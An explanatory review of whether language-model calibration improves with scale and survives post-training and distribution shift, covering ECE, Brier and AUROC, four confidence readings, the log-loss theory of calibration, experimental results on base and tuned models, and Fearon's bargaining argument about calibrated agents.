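# Whether the calibration of AI systems improves with scale and survives post-training and distribution shift

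## What is calibration, and why expect it of capable AI?

An AI system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability the system assigns to its answer being correct, so 70% of the answers a calibrated system gives with 70% confidence are right. In the standard example, from weather forecasting, it rains on about 40% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain (Lu, Wu and colleagues, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, 2025). A system is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is lower.

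Calibration matters because people, and increasingly other programs, act on AI answers that they cannot check. It also matters because one line of argument about advanced AI assumes that more capable agents will come to hold calibrated beliefs, and so will not fight or fail through misjudgement. Developers publish little that would test this assumption. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

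### Measuring calibration

Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. Researchers usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's fall below it.

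Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right, an accuracy of 0.8, and 24 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The diagram then has two points, with the 0.9 answers below the diagonal and the 0.6 answers on it.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the share of answers in each:

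$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of answers. In the example, the first bin contributes 0.6 × 0.1 and the second contributes 0, so the ECE is 0.06.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, calculated without bins. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. At confidence 0.9, each of the 48 right answers adds 0.01 to the total and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.81. At confidence 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 19.8, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.198.

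A forecaster could instead assign a confidence of 0.72 to each of the model's 100 answers, 72 of which are right. All the answers would fall in a single bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE would be 0. But the confidences wouldn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this failure. It would be 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, slightly worse than the overconfident model's 0.198. Calibration alone therefore shows neither knowledge nor discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

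The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the model in the example scores about 0.62. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, so if the model reported 0.8 where it now reports 0.9, its ECE would fall to zero but its AUROC would not change.

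| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| Says 0.8 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| Always says 0.72 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.5 |

The Brier score ranks these three sensibly because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected penalty is

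$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the reported probability, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Moving the reported probability away from that point in either direction therefore worsens the expected score.

ECE gives no such guarantee, and on a finite sample it can favour the less informative forecaster. Lu and colleagues imagine $n$ events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from near 0 to 1. A forecaster that reports each probability correctly spreads its forecasts over $m$ bins, with about $n/m$ events in each, and chance alone produces a measured error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. A forecaster that always says one half gets a better score, because all its forecasts fall in one bin, where chance produces an error of only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The problem also occurs with real networks. Among image classifiers that Lu and colleagues tested,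 the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they went from 2,000 bins to 5. Comparing two models by ECE therefore requires attention to both binning and accuracy, since a model that gets more answers right can show a lower ECE without being any better at estimating whether its answers are right.

A model can be calibrated without being able to flag its mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence, it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Flagging mistakes takes discrimination, which means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore rely on discrimination when they argue for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time, the better of which flags its 10% of mistakes.

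### Four ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, rather than publishing a probability as a weather forecaster does, so researchers have to decide what counts as its confidence. They mostly use four measures.

Token-probability confidence comes straight from the mechanism. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. For an answer made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_k$ to a question $q$:

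$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_k \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less probable. Researchers therefore often take the $k$-th root of the probability of a $k$-token answer before comparing answers of different lengths. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the answer's letter directly.

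To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, then asks the model whether it is true or false and takes the probability of "true". Stated confidence is a figure or phrase that the model reports, such as "I am 80% sure". Sampling confidence can be measured without self-report if the researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and calculates the share of samples that give the same answer.

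These readings can disagree about a single answer. Asked when a certain bridge opened, a model might put 0.4 on the tokens of "1932", give that year in 10 of 16 samples, put 0.8 on "true" when asked to check it, and report that it is 95% sure. The token probability belongs to a particular string, so it drops when the model could phrase the same answer in several ways. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning fixes that, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain of it. P(True) depends on how well the model judges an answer it is shown. A stated figure is generated text, which is all that most users and most programs that call a model see. Its value depends on how the prompt asks for it and on what kinds of answer the training encouraged. A model can therefore be calibrated by one reading and badly miscalibrated by another, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der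 Wense note that earlier studies found mismatches in both directions.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three of the readings on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family. The study sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions and measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that takes the root mean square of the gaps. Stated confidence and P(True) both clustered near certainty whether or not the answer was right, with errors of 0.70 and 0.78. Sampling confidence had an error of 0.25 and discriminated far better, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with less than 0.6 for each of the other two.

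An error of 0.25 is still large, and sampling had other faults. When Matta and colleagues reworded a question without changing its meaning, sampling confidence moved by 0.16 on average. On questions that take two steps to answer, supplying the answer to the first step can only make the question easier, yet the model's confidence fell on 31% of them. A result from one reasoning model on one kind of question does not settle which way of reading confidence is best in general. For instruction-tuned models, earlier work had sometimes found stated confidence better calibrated than raw token probabilities. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its confidence was read.

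### Training stages, temperature scaling and distribution shift

How developers build language models explains a good deal of the difference between readings. In the first stage, text prediction, the model trains on a very large body of text and learns to assign high probability to whichever token comes next. The resulting base model is often fairly well calibrated. All later training is called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores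 highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reasoning training mostly relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out a chain of thought and then a final answer, and earns a reward if the answer passes an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or comparison with a known solution in mathematics. In the plain version of RLVR, a right answer earns the same reward however confident the model was.

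Developers can also adjust confidence after training. The most common method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017. A network computes a raw score for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The developer picks the temperature that fits best on held-out data, meaning questions with known answers that were not used in training. Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so it does not change accuracy.

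A single temperature can't always correct every confidence level. If the 100 questions in the earlier example had two options each, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower the overconfident 0.9 answers to 0.8, which matches their accuracy, but it would also lower the 0.6 answers, which needed no correction, to 0.56. The fitted temperature would therefore fall between 1, which leaves the 0.6 answers unchanged, and 1.6.

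The other limit is that a correction is fitted to particular data and may not work on other data. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or outcome rates a system was trained or tuned on and those that occur in use. The forecaster that always gives 0.72 has an ECE of 0 on its own 100 questions, but on a harder set, where the model gets 40% right, its ECE is 0.32. Matta and colleagues conclude more generally that calibration is a property of a confidence measure together with a set of questions. A model can also look calibrated on average while being overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography, if the errors cancel out.

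### The premise that capable agents become calibrated

The argument about advanced AI runs in three steps.

1. Accurate beliefs pay. An agent that acts on wrong probabilities does worse than one that acts on right ones, so training and competition both favour accuracy.
2. More capable agents therefore shed systematic error. They still lack information and still get things wrong, but not in a direction that anyone could predict.
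3. Conflicts that arise because one side misjudges the other's strength or intentions therefore disappear.

Writing on superintelligence calls the second step epistemic efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, when the observer cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we should not expect its guess to be 10% too high, because it could use any reasoning that would reveal the error to us. The concept is modeled on a liquid stock market, where prices are often wrong but seldom in a way that a bystander can predict. Efficiency implies calibration almost directly, because an observer who knew that an agent's 90% claims came true only 80% of the time could predict its errors.

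Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would be lethal to humanity, also rely on epistemic efficiency in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site. They use it to argue against the hope of outwitting a superintelligence. They add that efficiency requires a large gap in skill, which matters for evidence from present systems. A chess player who is only moderately better than you still makes blunders that you can correctly spot. One commenter on the Arbital page had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency, and someone who replied conceded that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion needs.

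Yudkowsky also expects something close to the third step. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he thinks artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will reach agreements that minimise conflict and give each at least what it could have won by fighting. Ideally, they would read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared goal that reflects the bargain. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay, makes a similar forecast but relies more on AI enforcing treaties than on better beliefs. Its author guesses, without confidence, that powerful AIs could resolve enough of their uncertainty about one another by inspecting each other's weights or jointly training a successor. Others treat the claim as open. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out to assess whether AGIs would figure out how to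 avoid conflict, and *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) argues that capability alone is not sufficient.

Much of this discussion goes back to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It starts from the fact that fighting is costly, so both sides would be better off with a settlement that matched the expected result of a war without the destruction. Fearon imagines two sides dividing 100 dollars. Either can start a fight that costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 30 dollars to each side on average, so both do better under any split that gives each more than 30.

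Mistaken beliefs can wipe out that range. If each side is sure it would win, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no division of 100 dollars gives both of them 80. Smaller errors can do it too. In this example the limit is 70%: if both sides put their chance of winning any higher than that, each wants more than half of the money and no deal is left. More generally, let side A put its own chance of victory at $p$ and side B put its own at $r$, with costs $c_A$ and $c_B$ as shares of the stake. If neither side minds risk, an acceptable deal exists only while

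$$p + r - 1 \le c_A + c_B.$$

The left-hand side is the combined overconfidence, and peace survives as long as it does not exceed the combined cost of war.

Fearon gives three reasons why two sides might both expect to win. Emotional commitments can bias their estimates. The world is complicated, so analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions. Or each side may know things that the other does not. The first two are failures of judgement, which capable agents should outgrow if the premise is right. The third is compatible with perfect calibration, since two calibrated forecasters with different evidence can give different odds on the same battle. The two sides could in principle share what they know, but each has reason to hide its strength or bluff about it.

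Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so.

Intentions raise the same difficulty. In July 1914 Russian diplomats warned that Russia would not stand by if Austria moved against Serbia, but German leaders expected bluster and gave the warnings little weight. Fearon's other main explanation for war does not require misjudgement. Two sides can agree on the odds and on a fair division, and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep the deal once the balance of power shifts.

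## Why would learning to predict text make a model calibrated?

The argument that capable agents become calibrated starts from the claim that training favours accurate beliefs. This claim can be made precise for base models, because their training minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule. At each position in the training text, the model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

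Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a large batch of questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If we lump all the other answers together, the average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \text{ nats}.$$

With a probability of 0.6 instead, it would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673 \text{ nats},$$

and no other probability does better (0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.9 gives 0.984). Miscalibration therefore costs this model about 0.023 nats per question, and training that pushes the loss down should tend to remove it. The push weakens quickly as the gap closes, because the cost is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. At 62% confidence and 60% accuracy it is less than 0.001 nats.

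### When no correction lowers the loss

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to yes/no data. In its example, half the cases are "no", with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, one half from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression could predict one half for every input, which would be perfectly calibrated. But a sloping curve has a lower log loss, so minimising the loss produces that curve instead, and its probabilities are badly calibrated. The method can't correct them because an S-shaped curve can't match the steps in the true probability.

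Calibration therefore depends on whether the model could make the correction. For yes/no outcomes, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6, would lower its expected loss. This condition is called local loss optimality. It is local because the model is compared only with remapped versions of itself, so a model can meet it and still be far from the best possible predictor. Logistic regression can't perform most remappings, but a large neural network can with a few extra layers.

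*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter argument for a related result about whole texts. It considers all the strings to which a model assigns more than some fixed probability, and compares how often the model generates one of them with how often one appears in the training text. The difference between the two rates equals the slope of the loss as those strings' probabilities are scaled up or down, so if the rates differ, some rescaling would lower the loss. This argument checks only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

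Calibration in this sense doesn't stop a model from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues derive that a base model must make some errors if it fits its training text well. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, because birthdays follow no pattern. A calibrated model's uncertainty would show up as different dates when it is sampled repeatedly.

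### From tokens to meanings

Language models are trained to predict tokens, but users care about what an answer means. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory that connects the two. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up to the log loss on the whole answer. Training on tokens therefore also trains the model on whole answers. But "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are different strings, and the loss does not group them as the same answer.

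Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a function to group answers by meaning. The model's confidence is the total probability of the largest group, which they estimate by sampling. The model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer.

A correction to this confidence multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so they add to 1. In the example of 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best factor is 9/14, or about 0.64. The correction doesn't change the probabilities of the group's wordings relative to one another, so the loss falls by the same 0.023 nats as before, however many wordings the group contains.

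It takes only a little algebra to see why calibration and local loss optimality coincide here too. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, and multiply the largest group by $e^{\tau}$. The average loss changes by

$$\ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$, which is the calibration gap. If confidence is higher than accuracy, a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if accuracy is higher, a slightly positive $\tau$ lowers it. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex, no value of $\tau$ lowers the loss. So a model is calibrated at every level of confidence exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

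### Predicting the answer before writing it

An image classifier outputs its confidence directly, so a remapping is easy to apply. A language model outputs only the probability of each next token, so to lower an answer's probability from 70% to 60%, it has to start adjusting at the first token. At that point it must already distinguish this question from those where its answer would get 50%, which may need a different correction or none.

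Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened, the 70% answer is 1932, and each year is a single token. The model might begin with "1932", with "1934", or with "It", which leads to "It opened in 1932" 70% of the time and to another year otherwise. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the correction multiplies each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing with that token ends up in the largest group. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. With $e^{\tau} = 9/14$, the probability of "1932" drops by a seventh and that of "1934" rises by a third. The probability of "It" stays where it was, because the adjustment on that path comes later, when the model gets to the year.

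The arithmetic is easy for a network that can supply $g$ and its overall confidence. The theory's main condition is therefore that the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. It does not need to identify the right one. This condition is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less plausible for a problem that takes a page of working, because the final answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

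Not every step of the theory has a proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction to its confidence lowers its loss | Proved |
| Base models finish training with no easily learned correction left to make | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| The corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict its own spread of answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit could compute them |

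The argument depends mostly on the assumption in the middle row. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) contains the weaker claim. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then those corrections can't improve a slightly larger network that minimises the loss. Real training may not reach that minimum. The assumption is also plausible for a practical reason. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise, whereas people training image classifiers often cared about the error rate and kept going. Błasiok and colleagues make a similar point about data. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and many of them were poorly calibrated. Language models train on so much text that their loss on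 new text is nearly the same as their training loss.

### What the experiments found

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training with a loss that isn't proper, or when the model writes a chain of thought, but it doesn't rule out calibration in those cases. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families.

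The researchers used four sets of questions: school maths problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions picked to be hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). They took 10,000 questions from each set, or all of them if there were fewer. Each prompt included five solved examples in the style the model was supposed to use: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for maths only, a chain of thought. The model answered every question 50 times. For maths, the researchers mostly compared the final answers as text. For the other questions, they had another language model group the answers by meaning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that behaves much like ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

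| Model | Direct answers | Chain of thought (maths only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Many miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | Underconfident on school maths, overconfident on competition maths |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration held for both short answers and full sentences, and for most models under a billion parameters. But calibration could vary widely between settings. On competition maths, the calibration error of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranged from 0.024 to 0.951, which is close to the worst possible score, across the six combinations of model version (base or post-trained) and answer style.

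"Instruction-tuned" covers several kinds of training, so it is more informative to compare versions of a single model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a third version that received DPO after that fine-tuning. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was the fine-tuned version, which was still trained with log loss. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, they attribute the damage to instruction-tuning procedures in general, but the Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim, that the loss matters more than whether the model learned to follow instructions. The comparison covers only one lineage, though OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training show a similar contrast on multiple-choice questions.

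A different objective could cause overconfidence. Suppose the earlier answer that is right 60% of the time has one alternative, which is right the other 40%. If a model gets one point for a right answer and gives the better answer with probability $p$, its expected score is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. This score is highest when $p$ is 1, whereas expected log loss is lowest when $p$ is 0.6. DPO has a more complicated objective, but it doesn't tie the probability of an answer to how often the answer is right either.

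The chain-of-thought result is odder, because base models became underconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 chains arrive at the same number and the other 20 scatter over many wrong ones. The model's confidence is then 0.6. But if the most common answer is almost always right, as Nakkiran and colleagues found on school maths, confidence should be near 1. A single chain would be right about 60% of the time, so 0.6 is a fair estimate for one chain, but the majority answer deserves more trust than its vote share suggests. The same base models were calibrated on the same maths questions, though less accurate, when they had to answer at once, so the subject itself doesn't explain the underconfidence. Writing out the working lets a model reach answers it couldn't have predicted beforehand, which violates the theory's condition.

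### A probe of the condition

Nakkiran and colleagues also tried to measure the condition directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added a LoRA adapter to each, which is a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original ones stay fixed. They trained the adapter to give the final answer to a school maths question immediately, with the same probabilities as in 50 samples from the original model. When the original model used chain of thought, the adapter had to predict the final answer without the reasoning. They then measured how far the adapter's distribution was from the original model's on questions left out of the training.

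The original model was well calibrated where the adapter came close, but not elsewhere. The probe is useful because it needs no answer key. It predicts whether a model's confidence will match its accuracy by testing only whether the model's answers can be predicted from the question.

The evidence is thin, with only 15 points covering five model sizes and three answer styles, all from one model family and one set of questions. Nearly all the points with poor prediction and poor calibration are chain-of-thought runs, so some other feature of chains of thought could produce the same correlation. The most interesting point is the exception, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences. It was a base model giving direct answers, so a simple rule based on model type would have misclassified it as calibrated, but the probe correctly flagged it as poorly calibrated.

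Other researchers have put the same kind of prediction to practical use. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small network that learns to predict how much a model's answers will vary in meaning, based on the model's internal state after it has processed the prompt. This would avoid repeated sampling.

### No visible effect of scale

Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models answering directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish how much data and computing power went into a model. The result suggests that calibration does not come from capability, and it fits the theory, in which scale plays no explicit part.

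This finding warrants caution for two reasons. Most of these models already had small errors, which left little room for improvement. Scale could also still matter indirectly if a very small model can't predict its own answers, as the 0.5-billion-parameter exception suggests. The finding differs from earlier work on multiple-choice questions, where calibration improved with size, including in Anthropic's 2022 series of models.

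In the overconfident settings, more accurate models tended to have smaller calibration errors, largely because accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is always certain has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 0.1 on average. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between calibration error and accuracy. In the underconfident settings, calibration error fell only as accuracy approached 100%, and they are not sure that this pattern is robust.

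### Where the argument stops working

A model lowers its log loss by matching its training text, even when the text is wrong. If most pages that discuss a question repeat a misconception, the model achieves a low loss by giving that misconception a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. Strictly, their theory predicts calibration only on the distribution the model trained on. They argue that pretraining data is so broad that a model behaves as if it had also trained on ordinary question sets. This is reasonable for trivia, but it doesn't cover questions unlike anything in the data.

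To be calibrated on each subject, and not only on average, a model also has to tell the subjects apart so that it can apply a different correction to each. That was easy with four question sets as distinct as these. It would be harder if the questions on which a model is overconfident looked just like the rest.

The theory covers only the probability of the most likely answer. A model would have to learn far too many corrections to get the probability of every possible answer right. The experiments measured confidence by sampling, so they don't show whether a base model's stated confidence is calibrated.

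Sampling can also bias confidence estimates. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, point out that the usual procedure picks the most common answer and estimates its confidence from the same samples. If an answer is the most common partly by luck, it will look more probable than it is. For example, if two answers each have a probability of one half, the more common one among 50 samples will have a share of about 0.56 on average. The bias is largest on hard questions where the top answers are nearly tied, and disappears as the number of samples grows. Wang and colleagues suggest picking the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its frequency with another. Nakkiran and colleagues used one batch for both, so their models may look slightly more confident than they are. This bias can't explain why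 base models with a chain of thought looked underconfident.

Long texts are a more serious problem, even for base models trained on log loss. During training, a model always continues text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, and small errors build up. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that the entropy of generated text, meaning the model's average uncertainty about its next word, drifts as the text gets longer. In a calibrated model, this entropy should equal the model's log loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the two in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, using base models from about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters and passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy was higher than log loss, and the gap widened with length.

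Model size helped very little. The error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for Wikipedia passages and stories, and to the power −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare events. Ordinary text contains many things that a model sees only once in training, and more data always brings new ones. When the model generates one of them, the rest of the text can go wrong. Code has fewer of these rare events. Their simplified model predicts an exponent of −0.10 for stories, which means that cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

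This is consistent with the link between calibration and loss. A correction that fixes the entropy without raising the loss exists in principle, but the known version requires adding up probabilities over every possible text, which no one can compute. Cao and colleagues prove that a feasible procedure exists given a tool that can predict from the beginning of a text how uncertain the rest will be. The correction for long texts, like the one for short answers, depends on predicting what the model will go on to write.

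## Does calibration error fall as models grow?

Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of training data, or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). These three usually rise together. A language model's training compute is roughly proportional to its parameters times its training tokens, so a larger model trained on the same data takes more compute. Most studies of calibration compare models by parameter count because developers of open models publish it.

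The best evidence would come from base models that differ only in size. Leading laboratories rarely publish their base models, so most controlled comparisons use open ones and stop at about 70 billion parameters. Moonshot AI released a larger base model, Kimi-K2-Base, in 2025, but the main series used to compare sizes don't include it.

### Image classifiers

The idea that scale harms calibration came from image recognition. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern one got more images right, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) also grew substantially when the researchers increased either depth or width alone.

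Guo and colleagues suggested an explanation based on log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. That confidence is justified on the training images but not on new ones. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, its probability estimates for test images got worse, as measured by log loss, even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Larger networks can fit their training images more closely, so they can become more overconfident in this way. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

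*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families. Several recent families, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration error after temperature scaling, but the differences between families were too large for size to explain.

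Minderer and colleagues also separated the effect of model size from that of data. They compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data raised accuracy but barely changed the ECE after temperature scaling, which was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Longer training made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Model size, data and training time therefore had different effects, which a comparison of "small" and "large" models would not have distinguished.

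Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 much smaller image classifiers, with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-100. In one family, ECE rose from 0.013 in the smallest model to 0.110 at 1.2 million parameters, then fell to 0.082 at 4.7 million. In the other, it kept rising with size, from 0.016 to 0.072. The smallest model in the first family, with an ECE of 0.013, classified only 42% of images correctly.

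Alnemari and colleagues attribute that low ECE mainly to the model's average confidence matching its overall accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because ECE is calculated bin by bin and the model's confidence varied, averaging 0.57 when it was right and 0.32 when it was wrong. For its ECE to be 0.013, the model must have been close to calibrated in most of the bins it used.

The process that Guo and colleagues described happens only when a network has nearly memorised its training data. Language models train on too much text to come close to memorising it, so there is less reason to expect larger ones to become overconfident in this way.

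### Multiple-choice questions

The best-known evidence that calibration improves with size comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each was trained on 850 billion tokens, so parameters and compute varied while data stayed fixed.

The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and four other sets, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA. Each prompt labelled the options with letters, and the researchers took the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option. They calculated ECE from the option with the highest probability on each question, using ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

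Calibration error fell with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included five worked examples instead of none. The examples came from the same test as the question, and for BIG-bench from the same task, so they showed the model the kind of question as well as how to answer. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for them. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, so listing the answer options may explain their good calibration there.

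Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. A written answer usually takes several tokens, while a letter takes one. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities if the model didn't see the options, because it could split its probability between different wordings of the same answer.

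A more revealing test replaced the last option with "none of the above". A question about the first US president might then offer Barack Obama, George Washington and "none of the above". This change sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and providing 5 or 20 worked examples did not fix this.

An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the options. If the question is who the first US president was, the model can put most of its probability on Washington because he is a much better answer than Obama. To use "none of the above" properly, it must also assess whether the best option is good enough. Good calibration on standard exams therefore doesn't show that a model can estimate how likely a claim, considered on its own, is to be true.

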